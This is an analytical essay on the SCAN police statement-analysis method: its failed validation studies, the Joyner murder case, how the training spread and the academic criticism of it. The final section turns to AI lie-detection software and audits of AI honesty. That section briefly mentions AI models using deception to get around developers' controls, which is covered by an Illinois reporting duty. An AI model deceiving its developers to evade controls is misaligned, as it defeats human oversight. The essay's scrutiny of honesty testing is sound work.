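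LSI also says that SCAN's purpose is to clear the innocent, but clearing them depends on detecting lies, because the analyst has to recognise that an innocent person's statement is true. Suppose 100 employees write statements after a theft and ten of them took part in it. In the 2016 Maastricht experiment, classification by the SCAN criteria correctly identified 53% of the true accounts after cross-validation and wrongly classed about 50% of the false ones as true. At those rates, an analyst would clear about 48 of the 90 innocent employees and five of the ten thieves. Almost one in ten of the people cleared would be a thief, about the same share as among all 100 employees.

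### Why confirmations are easy to collect

Outside confirmation is less impressive if it is easy to get by chance. The hardware shop assistant's statement has ten lines. Suppose that asking about any of three particular lines would produce a new fact that the police could check. A detective who picked four lines at random and asked about each would find at least one such fact five times out of six, because only 35 of the 210 ways of choosing four lines miss all three. After a year, this detective would have a long list of confirmed results and could sincerely recommend the method to colleagues, even though it selects lines at random.

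Drawing sentences from a hat at random turns up an average of 1.2 facts per statement. To help an investigation, SCAN would have to turn up more than that, and more than a detective would find by reading the statement with some care.

Travis Marsh, the Indiana captain who called SCAN a faith-based system, told the South Bend Tribune that it usually put him on the right track. He had applied it to statements in dozens of investigations, from arson to sexual assault. He recalled a sergeant who tested him with the statements of a victim, a suspect and a witness in a burglary, all of them women. Marsh concluded, correctly by his account, that the suspect was a "disgruntled former lover" of the victim. An experiment that only records verdicts of "true" or "false" would not capture a real lead like this. But this is a single story, Marsh told it himself and it reflects well on him, and the statements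 may have contained clues that any attentive reader would have noticed.

The Rangers' rule about corroboration is sensible and gives some protection to a suspect who confesses falsely. But officers can only corroborate what they look into. The SCAN verdict makes no difference if they check every statement equally thoroughly. If they check the "truthful" statements less thoroughly, a wrong verdict can lead them to stop looking at the right person, and corroborating the other statements may not reveal the mistake.

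### The written account and the marks on it

An investigator who uses SCAN first obtains an uninterrupted written account, which an analyst then marks. The account may be useful even without the analysis. A person who writes about a whole day usually mentions places, people and times, which the police can compare with receipts, phone records and other people's memories. The account also records the person's story before detectives reveal what they know.

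Police can ask for an open account without using SCAN. The interview that goes with CBCA also allows a free narrative. In *How investigators can avoid the traps of statement analysis*, an article on the police website Police1, Pearson considers open-ended questions essential because they encourage people to tell the whole story without interruption. According to LSI's website, former students report a dramatic increase in the information they obtain. That may well be true, but the open request alone could explain it. SCAN's instruction not to cross anything out may even make the account worse by discouraging corrections.

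The marking is harder to assess because some of it resembles ordinary good practice. Pearson also recommends reading a statement line by line, marking unexplained gaps in time or places where a detailed account suddenly becomes vague, and checking each one against records, camera footage or witnesses. But he denies that pronouns or qualifiers are reliable signs of deception by themselves, and he notes that "I think it was around nine" often just means the writer is unsure.

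A detective who followed Pearson's advice would stop at line 7 of the shop assistant's statement, just as a SCAN analyst would. The analyst might also ask about the cat, Dave's unstated role and the words "the car". These extra questions could produce useful information, but they take time, and a shop assistant asked to explain writing "the car" instead of "my car" may decide that the detective's mind is already made up.

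SCAN could also help because marking a statement in six colours forces a busy officer to read it slowly. Slow reading could lead the officer to good questions even if the colours meant nothing. In that case, the officer could get the same benefit from a short checklist.

### What SCAN adds

The question for a police force is therefore about SCAN's incremental validity. When SCAN serves to choose questions, the natural measure of this is not added accuracy but the number of extra useful facts that the answers provide:

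gain from SCAN = facts obtained with SCAN − facts obtained without it

Both figures have to come from similar cases, with equally experienced officers who spend the same amount of time on them.

Bogaard and colleagues (2021) argue that SCAN adds nothing to the judgement of experienced detectives. They cite Smith's Home Office study and the experiment by Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke, in which officers who used SCAN did no better than officers who did not. Because both comparisons concern judgements about who is lying, they are a good reason not to use SCAN for that purpose, but they do not show whether a SCAN analyst would suggest better questions than a colleague without the training.

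The low agreement between analysts gives some reason to doubt that SCAN helps, because the follow-up advice in Dutch police reports was based on criteria that raters often could not agree were present. But low agreement doesn't settle the question, since two good interviewers can ask different questions about the same statement and both learn something.

### What users and researchers think of it

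Researchers in Belgium and the Netherlands have argued for years about whether SCAN is useful. Marc Bockstaele, a criminologist now at Ghent University, asked in the title of a 2008 book chapter whether it was a useful instrument in interrogations. In 2016, Bogaard, Meijer and Merckelbach published *Screenen met SCAN? Liever niet* ("Screening with SCAN? Preferably not") in the criminology journal Panopticon. The title of Bockstaele's 2019 article in the same journal set SCAN against experimental research. In 2021, after Bogaard and two colleagues had called SCAN pseudoscience in Panopticon, the next issue carried Bockstaele's "Heksenjacht op de SCAN" ("Witch-hunt against SCAN"; listed in researchportal.be, *Marc Bockstaele*).

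An experiment on SCAN verdicts does not test whether SCAN helps detectives in interviews. But the Centre for Policing and Security (CPS) offered a Belgian course that presented SCAN as more than a source of questions, according to Bogaard and colleagues, who criticised the course. They report that CPS said SCAN is meant to find out whether a person is attempting to mislead, what the person is withholding, and whether the person may be involved in a crime. A detective who suspects that something is missing can ask about it, but judging that someone is misleading the police or involved in a crime means reaching a verdict.

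Goormans, Mergaerts and Vandeviver worked with CPS on *SCANning for truth*, which combined a literature review with an anonymous survey. Besides the 35 practitioners, they questioned 13 scholars. Seven of the scholars considered themselves complete experts on SCAN, four considered themselves partial experts, and two said they were only familiar with it. The researchers chose the scholars deliberately as a comparison, not to represent the whole field.

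The practitioners were reluctant to abandon SCAN, although they applied incomplete versions of their own. It is unclear whether they had seen it produce good leads or had simply become used to a method they had spent time learning. Their good experiences also come from different versions of the method. Mark Miller, a homicide sergeant in Maryland who occasionally uses SCAN and calls it a "pretty good tool," compared it to cooking in an interview with ProPublica: "You might use salt in one dish, in the next you might use salsa."

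Goormans and her colleagues also report that SCAN is considered incompatible with Belgian law on police questioning. Suspects in Belgium may consult a lawyer before questioning and have one with them during it. This may be part of the difficulty, because a suspect who has just had legal advice may write a more careful statement, and the analyst can't tell which omissions the lawyer suggested. The researchers suggest several alternatives to SCAN and ways to help police switch to them.

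Researchers on lie detection are more hostile to SCAN than the practitioners are. Bogaard and colleagues invited 55 people who had recently published on verbal lie detection to judge it, and 25 of them, from ten countries, replied. All but one thought it fell short of the academic standard required to teach it to investigators, and 22 classed it as pseudoscience. Those who replied may not be typical of the 55, and they judged SCAN's scientific standing, not how many useful questions it suggests.

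### A trial of the questions

A police force could run a randomised trial to find out what SCAN adds. Every participant would write the same kind of open account, so the benefit of writing one would be the same in each group. A computer would then randomly assign each case to one of three ways of choosing the follow-up questions.

| Group | Who chooses the questions | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
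| SCAN | An experienced SCAN analyst | To measure what SCAN produces |
| Usual practice | An equally experienced detective without SCAN training | To measure what the police would obtain anyway |
| Slow reading | A similar detective, who marks gaps in time, place and people line by line | To separate SCAN's criteria from the benefit of careful reading |

Each analyst or detective would have the same amount of time to propose six questions, without giving a verdict. The interviewer would not know which group the questions came from. Neither would the assessors, who would count the new checkable facts in the answers. A fact would count as new if it was not already in the case file, and as checkable if the police could confirm or refute it without relying on the writer. For example, the name of a bar and a card payment there at about ten would count, but "I stopped at a bar" hardly would.

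The assessors should record whether each fact was correct and whether it helped or hurt the writer. Otherwise SCAN could score well by producing many incriminating details while missing the ones that would clear somebody.

Suppose the usual questions produce an average of three new facts per case, with a standard deviation of two. A comparison of two groups would need about 63 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of one fact per case, and about 250 in each to have the same chance of detecting an increase of half a fact.

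In a smaller trial, a SCAN analyst and an ordinary detective could each propose questions about the same statement. The interviewer would ask all the questions in random order, and the assessors would trace each fact to the question that produced it. This trial would need fewer cases because it would compare the two sets of questions within each case, though an answer to one question might make another redundant.

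If SCAN did well in the trial, police would have a good reason to use it for planning interviews. They would still have no reason to report that a statement is deceptive, because the trial would not have tested whether SCAN can detect lies.

### Ricky Joyner and the second suspect

Police in Elkhart, Indiana, used SCAN to reach verdicts on suspects' statements. Sandra Hernandez, 25, had dinner with Ricky Joyner, 29, who worked for the same door manufacturer, on 2 March 1992, the last night anyone is known to have seen her alive. Joyner told police he took her home after dinner and a film and never saw her again. According to ProPublica and the South Bend Tribune, some witnesses said he had new scratches on his face and hand the next day, which he blamed on doors falling on him at work. He also had a criminal record. The other suspect was a married co-worker who told police he had been seeing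 Hernandez. On 15 April, a farmer found her body in a field in the neighbouring county.

Both men answered the same questionnaire, and Detective Steve Rezutko judged the co-worker truthful and Joyner deceptive, partly because Joyner had left out "I".

Another of Joyner's answers supports the simpler explanation that he found the form difficult. When asked how he felt after completing it, he wrote "Yes", which looks like the answer to a different question. He also had not finished high school.

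Joyner's account did contain useful leads. He wrote that he had gone out to eat with Hernandez, seen a film, taken her home, stopped at a bar and spent the night with a girlfriend. A detective could ask him to name the bar and the girlfriend, then check with both, without analysing his pronouns.

In a 1994 deposition, Rezutko described his training as "not great". He had attended two schools, including a week in Indianapolis under Sapir, who developed the method, and had done perhaps 40 or 50 analyses by then. His experience was modest, but the trained rater in the Maastricht experiment had taken only a three-day course. SCAN's defenders therefore can't easily dismiss Rezutko's report as the work of somebody who had never learned the method.

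The report's effect is less clear. ProPublica and the Tribune found that detectives "essentially cleared" the co-worker and focused only on Joyner. Police searched Joyner's apartment and car but apparently never searched the co-worker's home or vehicle, according to Joyner's lawyer and a detective's summary of the evidence.

SCAN was only one of several reasons the police had to suspect Joyner rather than the co-worker. They had suspected Joyner soon after Hernandez disappeared, and a polygraph examination had also classed him as deceptive and the co-worker as truthful. Prosecutors called the co-worker's alibi "ironclad", though only his wife could vouch for him after 8 p.m. Police searched Joyner's apartment two days after Hernandez was reported missing, so the search may have come before the SCAN analysis. The record does not show what they would have done without SCAN.

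The matching results may have made the police more confident than they should have been. Tossing a coin for each man would have matched the polygraph on both men one time in four. If Rezutko already knew the polygraph results when he read the questionnaires, the match was even weaker evidence.

Juries convicted Joyner of murder in 1994 and again in 1998. The Indiana Supreme Court threw out the first conviction because the judge had excluded evidence that pointed to the co-worker, but it upheld the second in 2000. The prosecution's most important evidence was a comparison between a rubbish bag from Joyner's apartment and the one around Hernandez's head. Two statisticians who reviewed the comparison for the reporters thought the experts had greatly overstated what it showed. A jail informant also testified against Joyner. He had asked the prosecutor for help with his own sentence, and the prosecutor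 supported his early release seven weeks after the first conviction.

In 2019 Joyner still maintained his innocence and was due for release the following year. The problems with the evidence don't prove that he was innocent or that the co-worker was guilty, and the SCAN report doesn't help to decide between them.

### How an early verdict narrows a search

A SCAN verdict can influence a trial even if it is never presented in court, because it can determine which evidence the police find. Pearson warns that once investigators form an early assumption, they can overlook evidence that contradicts it. They may also never collect that evidence. By the time they reconsider a suspect they had cleared, a camera system may have overwritten its recordings, and witnesses may have forgotten the evening in question.

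An invented example, with figures unrelated to Elkhart, shows how this can affect a case. In each of 100 murders, police have two suspects, one of whom is guilty. Searching the guilty suspect's home turns up genuine evidence 60% of the time. Searching the innocent suspect's home turns up something that wrongly looks incriminating 10% of the time. Police can search both homes, or only the home of the suspect rated deceptive on a worthless test.

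| What the police find | Cases if they search both homes | Cases if they follow the worthless test |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence against the guilty suspect | 60 | 30 |
| Only misleading evidence against the innocent suspect | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing | 36 | 65 |

Following the worthless test halves the number of cases in which police find genuine evidence, and it makes the evidence they do find less trustworthy. When police search both homes, they find evidence against only the innocent suspect in 4 of the 64 cases where they find anything, or 6%. When they follow the test and search only one home, this happens in 5 of 35 cases, or 14%. A jury would see the item from the search but might never learn why police had searched only one home.

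Police can't search everybody, so a good test would help them decide where to start. If the test identified the guilty suspect 80% of the time, police would find genuine evidence in 48 cases and only misleading evidence in two, with half as many searches as before. The harm in the example comes from relying on a test that does no better than chance.

SCAN seldom appears in court, where a defence lawyer could challenge it in front of a jury. In one exception, a 1997 trial in North Carolina, a social worker trained in SCAN testified against a foster mother accused of child abuse. The social worker considered it a sign of deception that the foster mother had written "I brushed my teeth" on a questionnaire, and a sign of abuse that she had called the child "the baby". ProPublica cites a local newspaper's report that some spectators rolled their eyes at the testimony. The foster mother was acquitted.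 When police use the same reasoning only to choose a suspect, prosecutors can present whatever the investigation finds without mentioning SCAN.

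## How did SCAN spread, and why did criticism not stop it?

SCAN spread as a cheap course that officers recommended to one another, and the agencies that paid for it did not have to show that it worked. Researchers were publishing warnings by 2001, but police forces were still buying the training in 2019. The warnings may have had some effect on the US government, because nearly all the federal spending that reporters could date came before the government's own critical review in 2016.

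### The customers

According to ProPublica, LSI's website in 2019 listed 417 American agencies that had received SCAN training, from small-town police departments to the military. The list was incomplete, since the reporters found other buyers in purchasing databases and public records. But 417 is not a count of current users, because an agency may be listed only because a few officers once took the course. The United States has roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies, so even a list twice as long would cover only about one in twenty. Police in Australia, Belgium, Canada, Israel, Mexico, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom have also received SCAN training.

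SCAN looked more dominant at a seminar that Vrij gave in the summer of 2006. He asked about 100 criminal investigators from several countries which lie detection tool they used most, and the most frequent answer on both sides of the Atlantic was SCAN. This surprised Vrij. He had not planned to cover SCAN in his 2008 textbook because so little research on it existed, but he then gave it a chapter. Investigators who attend a seminar on lie detection probably use such tools more than their colleagues do, so their answers are weak evidence about police in general. They do suggest that SCAN was more widely used than its rivals among officers who used any tool.

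ProPublica obtained documents from 40 state and local agencies that had bought SCAN training, most of them in the previous ten years. Some of the records show both the price and the number of people trained:

| Buyer | Year | Amount paid | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison, New Jersey | 2014 | $2,500 | 5 | $500 |
| Franklin County Sheriff's Office, Ohio | 2017 | $999.99 | 4 | $250 |
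| Louisville police, Kentucky | 2017 | $5,000 | 12 | $417 |
| Texas Rangers | 2017 | $4,999, plus $10,265 for travel | 26 | $192, or $587 with travel |
| Texas Rangers | 2019 | About $10,000, including travel | 17 | About $590 |

Federal agencies spent more. The State Department bought SCAN training for $132,500 in 2014. The Defense Department paid LSI $16,320 in 2012, at least $41,000 in 2014 and $97,000 in 2015. A Pentagon spokesperson said these contracts were for offices that deal with the drug trade and global threats.

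### Warnings and purchases, year by year

The table lists the main warnings alongside the purchases and courses with known dates. Where a warning and a purchase fall in the same year, the purchase may have come first.

| Year | Warning | Purchase or course |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Smith, writing for the Home Office, does not recommend that British police adopt SCAN | |
| 2002 | Masip, Garrido and Herrero, in Spain, find no evidence that SCAN can tell lies from truths | |
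| 2008 | Meijer, Vrij and Merckelbach find no scientific basis for SCAN in a review for a Dutch police research programme | |
| 2010 | | Dutch and Belgian officers attend Sapir's workshop in Ghent |
| 2012 | SCAN fails in the first experiment on a full set of its criteria | Defense Department, $16,320 |
| 2014 | SCAN fails in a second experiment, and a study of Dutch police cases finds low agreement on its criteria | State Department, $132,500; Defense Department, at least $41,000; Madison, $2,500 |
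| 2015 | Officers trained in SCAN judge statements no better than other officers | Defense Department, $97,000 |
| 2016 | SCAN fails in the largest experiment, and a US government review finds no research to support it | |
| 2017 | | Louisville, Franklin County and the Texas Rangers |
| 2018 | | FBI, at least $1,800; more than two dozen members of the Michigan State Police attend a workshop |
| 2019 | ProPublica and the South Bend Tribune publish their investigation | Texas Rangers, about $10,000 |
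| 2021 | Bogaard, Verschuere and Meijer call on a Belgian centre to stop teaching SCAN | |

Police could easily keep using SCAN despite the early warnings. The Spanish and Dutch reviewers both concluded that good studies were lacking, which, as Bogaard and colleagues noted in their 2021 article, left the question open. A police trainer who read either review could reasonably think that SCAN might still turn out to work. That became harder to believe after 2012, when experiments began to show SCAN failing, but by then the courses were well established and police were used to buying them.

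The federal government, itself a buyer of SCAN, also produced a warning about it. In 2009 President Obama banned waterboarding and similar torture, and the same order created a task force to study which interrogation methods work. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a joint body of the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department, carried out this research. It devoted one paragraph to SCAN in *Interrogation: A Review of the Science* (2016). The group wrote that investigators use SCAN widely "in spite of a lack of supporting research", but rarely use reality monitoring (RM), which has research behind it. It also objected that the studies usually cited in SCAN's favour lacked ground truth, meaning independent confirmation of which statements were true.

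A footnote in the group's account of SCAN mistakenly lists imprecise phrases such as "later", and changes in language that an analyst cannot justify, as signs of truth. Sapir treats both as signs of deception. The mistake doesn't weaken the group's conclusion, which rests on other researchers' studies.

Another footnote names the FBI, the CIA and US Army intelligence as users of SCAN, along with social workers, lawyers and fire investigators. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group took this list from earlier publications, not from the agencies' own records. But the FBI, the CIA and an Army intelligence office all reviewed the report, so each had a chance to object. LSI also lists the CIA as a customer. When ProPublica requested the CIA's records on SCAN, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

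The FBI bought SCAN training again in 2018, two years after the review, for $1,800. At LSI's 2013 prices, that would have covered the basic course for three people, so a single office could have made the decision. The purchase broke no rule in the review, because the paragraph on SCAN contains no recommendation and the group wrote that the report was not a manual for practitioners. However, the review's advice on spontaneous corrections contradicts SCAN. The group advises interrogators to look for them as a sign of truth, while SCAN counts them against the writer.

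Federal agencies also kept using the polygraph after a more direct warning. The US National Academy of Sciences advised the government not to rely on polygraph tests to screen employees for spies, because the results were too inaccurate. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group quoted this advice and listed more than half a dozen federal bodies that use the polygraph for various purposes, among them the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Secret Service. SCAN's survival is therefore not unusual, and it probably has as much to do with its buyers as with Sapir.

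Still, the purchases ProPublica found suggest that federal demand fell. The State and Defense Departments spent about $287,000 between 2012 and 2015, and the only later federal purchase in the figures is the FBI's $1,800. The review may have discouraged buyers, or the Defense Department may have already trained everyone it wanted to. Later contracts may also be missing, because the database behind most of these figures is incomplete. Sheriffs and state police, who had no part in the federal review, kept buying.

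### What has been on offer since 2019

The Austin Chronicle's *ARIC Trainings Teach Cops and Informants Junk Science* (2020) describes a three-day SCAN course that the Travis County Sheriff's Office in Texas hosted. A regional intelligence centre in Austin, where several agencies share information, promoted it. The course may have been the one that seven Texas Rangers attended in Austin in July 2019, so the article is not clear evidence of a newer sale.

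In November 2025, the Michigan State Police web page *Basic and Advanced SCAN* listed online versions of the basic and advanced courses and described SCAN as an effective technique for detecting deception. Both courses were registered with the state commission that sets standards for police training. But the page gives no dates, prices or teacher, and it may have stayed online after the courses ended.

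The Federal Aviation Administration's training academy still listed the *LSI Basic Course on SCAN* (2008) as "Active" in its catalogue in August 2026. People may still take the course, or the entry may not have been reviewed since 2008. The Michigan and federal listings show that public bodies still present SCAN as ordinary professional training, but not that anyone has recently paid for it.

If LSI closed, police forces could still buy similar training. The Nebraska Law Enforcement Training Center, for example, advertised a one-day "Statement Analysis" course for 28 September 2026, at $199 a person. Another company sells that course, so its students may not learn Sapir's rules.

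### A small bill and a loyal customer

The SCAN course is cheap enough that a police force can buy it without much thought. Officers need no equipment afterwards, and LSI promised in one flyer to turn every investigator into a "walking polygraph". Two of the prices, $999.99 and $4,999, are just below round numbers. That may be ordinary retail pricing, but it can also keep a purchase below the amount that requires a more senior official's approval.

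The fee is only part of the cost. In 2017, the Rangers paid twice as much for travel as for registration. The basic course also takes 26 hours, according to the Federal Aviation Administration. If an officer's time costs $40 an hour, Louisville's 12 officers spent about $12,500 of working time on a course with a $5,000 fee. These figures exclude the cost of any wrong leads the training might produce.

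Officers who want to get better at spotting lies are more likely to hear about SCAN than RM, because a company sells SCAN. The company sends brochures to training officers and provides a travelling teacher and a certificate at the end. RM is a coding scheme used by researchers. Coders can learn it in a few hours, so a low price can't explain why police chose SCAN instead.

Each agency also spent so little on SCAN that it had little reason to test the method itself. If one agency had paid for a trial, the others would have got the results free. If the 417 agencies on LSI's list had each contributed $100, they would have raised $41,700, probably enough for a useful trial. By comparison, student participation in the Maastricht experiment would have cost about €880 if all 117 students had chosen the €7.50 voucher, not counting the researchers' time.

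The Defense Department awarded its SCAN contracts to LSI without competitive bidding because, as with any branded course, only one company could supply the training. If the department had asked for training that makes officers better at judging written statements, other suppliers could have bid, and the department would have needed some way to compare their results. Sole-source buying therefore removed one occasion for asking whether SCAN worked. It did not create the demand for SCAN, and the contract records do not show why anyone at the department wanted it.

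Some of the demand came from satisfied students, who could still recommend the course to colleagues decades after taking it. In 2017 Brian Burzynski, a company commander in the Texas Rangers, emailed his fellow majors that SCAN training was "really, really cheap" and the technique "way better than a polygraph", ProPublica reported. He had taken courses in 1997 and 1998, including an advanced one in Sapir's home, before the Home Office study and almost all the experiments. The Rangers sent 26 people to the training in December 2017 and 17 more in 2019, and later in 2019 they promoted Burzynski to second-in-command.

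LSI's website also carries dozens of anonymous testimonials. One former student claims that since the course "everybody I meet just walks up to me and confesses!" Even a worthless method would receive sincere praise if enough people used it. If 10,000 former students each judged ten statements by tossing a coin, about ten of them would get all ten right, and about 107 would get at least nine right. LSI says it has had tens of thousands of students, so it could fill its website with success stories even if SCAN were no better than a coin toss. To judge SCAN from the testimonials, a reader would need to know how many students had tried it and been disappointed.

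Sapir seems to be persuasive in person. Sergeant Miller of the Maryland State Police called him "a phenomenal teacher", and at the Ghent workshop most of the officers Bogaard spoke to over lunch believed what they had heard. In a local television interview from the early 1990s, Sapir discussed the law professor Anita Hill, who had told a Senate committee that she had "a normal social life with other men" outside the office. He argued that only people who had once been labelled abnormal would call themselves normal, and asked the presenter who has a certificate to prove they are normal. The presenter was fascinated. The argument is quick and amusing, and nobody in a studio or a classroom can check it on the spot. Sapir gave no figures on how often people without that history describe their lives as normal.

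Public bodies then repeat his claims in their own name. According to the Michigan page, the basic course will show whether a subject is truthful, what they are concealing, and whether they were involved in the crime. CPS, the Belgian training centre, made the same three claims more cautiously, so both probably took them from LSI's publicity. Claims can also become simpler as they spread. In a hostile article in The Austin Chronicle, LSI's ambiguous "above 95%" became a claim that the technique is 95% effective in detecting deception.

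### Do the rules match what officers already believe?

SCAN might appeal to police because its rules match what they already think about liars. Bogaard, Meijer, Vrij and Merckelbach tested this idea in *Strong, but Wrong*. They questioned 95 Dutch detectives and interrogators, with an average of 22 years' experience, and 104 students. None reported any training in lie detection. Participants were given 28 features of a statement and said whether liars show each one more often than truth tellers, less often or equally often, or said they did not know.

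Eight of the 28 features belong only to SCAN. Bogaard and her colleagues report that both groups' beliefs matched SCAN on two of these, the pace of the story and the use of "I" with the past tense. The officers also thought, in line with SCAN, that liars say less about the main event. Contrary to SCAN, both groups thought denials were more common among liars. The researchers concluded that intuitive appeal does not explain SCAN's popularity.

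By the researchers' own standard, the two groups together agreed with SCAN on only one of the eight criteria, rather than two. The researchers required a *p* value below 0.01 to allow for the number of comparisons, and the result for "I" with the past tense was above that threshold in both groups (0.03 for students and 0.02 for officers).

The officers' individual answers are less clear-cut. The numbers below follow from the published percentages.

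| SCAN criterion | Agreed with SCAN | Believed the opposite | Saw no difference | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of allegations | 11 | 28 | 26 | 30 |
| Social introduction | 26 | 15 | 20 | 34 |
| Main event of the statement | 47 | 19 | 3 | 26 |
| Objective and subjective time | 35 | 8 | 13 | 39 |
| Missing information | 33 | 21 | 15 | 26 |
| First person singular, past tense | 19 | 6 | 17 | 53 |
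| Pronouns | 16 | 12 | 18 | 49 |
| Change in language | 21 | 14 | 19 | 41 |

On seven of the eight criteria, more officers agreed with SCAN than believed the opposite, although several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the most common answer overall was "don't know", which officers gave 298 times out of 760, compared with 208 answers that agreed with SCAN. More than half the officers had no opinion on pronouns, which students on the SCAN course learn to circle throughout a statement.

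The eight criteria also leave out those that SCAN shares with other methods, including admitting a lack of memory. Of the 95 officers, 43 thought that liars do this more often, consistent with SCAN, and 21 thought they do it less often, consistent with CBCA. The research favours CBCA on this point.

So SCAN goes beyond what detectives already believe but seldom contradicts it. An officer who has never thought about pronouns has no reason to resist a confident teacher's claims about them. The survey could not test whether training changes officers' beliefs, because it measured what they believed without any training. A researcher could ask the same questions at the start and end of a SCAN course, and again a year later.

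*Strong, but Wrong* also suggests that vague rules may appeal to officers because they can adapt them to their own needs. This fits the earlier finding of low agreement between analysts, and would help explain why officers with different habits can all feel that SCAN suits them.

### Confidence and missing feedback

Steven Drizin, a law professor who specialises in wrongful convictions, blames "hubris". He told ProPublica that police officers believe they can detect lies with great accuracy, and that tools such as SCAN confirm this belief. The Dutch survey gives his explanation only limited support. On a scale from 1 to 7, the officers rated their own skill at detecting deception at 3.92 on average, about the same as the students' 4.15. Officers with longer careers rated themselves a little higher, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.21). American officers may be more confident than Dutch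 ones. Some officers may also buy a method because they doubt their own judgement, and become overconfident only after the course. Detectives in Florham Park, New Jersey, promised colleagues in an announcement that SCAN would help them "know immediately" when someone was being deceptive.

Officers could correct their overconfidence if they regularly learned when they were wrong, but Bogaard and her co-authors point out that they rarely get this feedback. An officer would need to hear soon after each interview whether the person had lied, and in police work the answer often comes late or never. Most of the coin-tossing analyst's mistakes stayed hidden for the same reason.

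Travis Marsh, the Indiana captain, once applied SCAN to a note from his wife. It said that she and the children were doing one thing, but Marsh worked out from the wording that they had gone shopping. She has not left him a note in the 15 or more years since. A husband can check such a conclusion the same evening, which a detective usually can't do with a suspect. But Marsh told this story to a reporter two decades into his use of SCAN, and he would hardly have done so if his guess had been wrong.

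People can keep using almost any method of judging others because they remember its results selectively. In the experiments on contextual bias, outside information about a case swayed users of CBCA and RM as much as users of SCAN. Officers' tendency to see what they expect may therefore help explain why they are satisfied with SCAN, but not why they chose it over CBCA and RM.

### Little scrutiny in court

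Courts have rarely scrutinized SCAN because police use it to direct investigations and seldom offer it as evidence. ProPublica searched databases of court opinions from around the country and found very few mentions of it. The only example ProPublica describes is the foster mother's 1997 trial in North Carolina. She was acquitted, but there may have been other reasons to doubt the charge, so the acquittal doesn't show that the court rejected SCAN.

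CBCA grew out of trials, and courts in several countries had to decide whether to accept it, so its users had a reason to study its accuracy. LSI faced no similar pressure. In court, a defence lawyer can ask an expert witness for an error rate, and a judge can refuse to hear the expert if there isn't one. Courts do not screen evidence perfectly, as the disputed comparison of rubbish bags in the Joyner case shows.

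A lawyer must also know that the police used SCAN. Joyner's lawyer knew, and questioned the detective about it under oath. Outsiders find it harder to learn who uses the method. The prosecutor's office in Middlesex County, New Jersey, removed from its records the names of the people it had trained, saying that secrecy about "this specialized skill" was better for the public. The Virginia State Police estimated that its records would cost the reporters $35,007.09. The reporters asked more than 20 trained agencies for interviews, and most declined or did not reply.

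Because SCAN faces so few outside challenges, a police force may stop using it simply because its trained officers retire. In Elkhart, the last officer trained in it retired a couple of years before 2019. A lieutenant there could not say whether the department would use it again.

### The Belgian course

In Belgium, CPS offered a SCAN course every year. The centre's statutes require it to organise study days and courses at an academic level. In 2021 Bogaard and colleagues argued in the journal Panopticon that the centre was breaking this rule and should drop the course at once.

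To support the argument, they ran the survey mentioned earlier, in which 96% of the 25 researchers who responded judged SCAN unfit to teach to investigators and 88% called it pseudoscience. The average score was −59 on a scale from −100 (pseudoscientific) to +100 (scientific). They had invited 55 people, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed articles on verbal lie detection since 2016, or at least one on SCAN. They registered the survey plan in advance and made the data public.

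The survey found little support for SCAN among academics who study verbal lie detection, but its percentages describe only those who answered, and people with strong opinions about SCAN may have been more willing to answer. If all 30 people who did not reply had disagreed with the majority, which is very unlikely, 44% of the 55 people contacted would have judged SCAN unfit to teach and 40% would have called it pseudoscience. The respondents rated their own knowledge of SCAN at 3.36 out of 5, so many were not specialists in it. Most of their opinions probably rest on the same few experiments, so their agreement is not additional evidence that SCAN fails.

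Bogaard and colleagues define pseudoscience as a practice that presents itself as science but does not follow the rules of science and lacks the support of the scientific community. They object that the strong claims made for SCAN have never changed in response to the research. They stress that low accuracy and subjectivity alone do not make a test pseudoscience, because theories and tests often fail, and scientists are then supposed to revise or abandon them.

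The label "pseudoscience" is a fair criticism of a method with "scientific" in its name, but under this definition it depends on how people treat evidence, not on whether the method works. A pseudoscientific test could be accurate by luck. The definition also considers community support, which makes the survey slightly circular, because the experts' low opinion of SCAN helps qualify it as pseudoscience. The experiments give a police force a better reason to avoid SCAN than the label does, but the label was more relevant to CPS, which had promised courses at an academic level.

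Bockstaele's "witch-hunt" article followed in the next issue. CPS itself took part in the 2022 survey of practitioners and scholars that suggested alternatives to SCAN.

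## What does SCAN's history imply for those who buy assessments of AI honesty?

Companies now sell software that does what Sapir's students do by hand. Mark Carson, the founder of Deceptio.ai, a startup in St. Petersburg, Florida, took the idea from a book by Mark McClish on detecting deception in written words, and McClish became his business partner, according to FOX 13 News' *Can you tell is someone is lying?* (2023). The software gives each statement a "truth probability score" in under a second. Carson said that any score under 85% signifies intentional deceit, Parker reports in *St. Pete startup uses AI to detect lies*. If the score were a probability, 84 of every 100 statements that scored 84% would be true, but Carson's rule would call all 100 deceitful. Carahsoft's *AI-Powered Deception Detection at Scale*, a sales page aimed at the US government and military, lists assessing candidates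 for top-secret work among the software's uses. The page gives no accuracy figures, and Deceptio.ai does not seem to have published a validation study.

According to FIS International's *Using non human means for deception detection*, the Spanish National Police screened written reports with a similar product, a program called VeriPol, and then dropped it, partly for lack of scientific rigour. That source is a commercial blog post, not the strongest evidence. The European Union's AI Act treats AI that police use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk and will require suppliers to declare how accurate such systems are.

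These products assess people. A separate market is developing for tests of whether an AI system is honest, and buyers of those tests could repeat some of the mistakes police made with SCAN.

### Who has to buy an assessment?

Some AI developers will soon have to pay outsiders to examine them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. A draft federal bill would require licensed auditors for large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

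The Illinois law also gives developers a reason to look for deception in particular. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours if it has good reason to believe that a model used deception to get around the developer's controls. The duty applies only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke deception.

But the auditor's job is to check compliance. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess the developer's internal controls and describe how the audit was done. The audit clause does not require proof that a test works. A developer could promise in its published safety framework to run a certain honesty test before every release, keep that promise, and pass the audit even if the test were no better than SCAN. The law does tell auditors to follow best practices, so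 a conscientious auditor might still ask for evidence that the test works.

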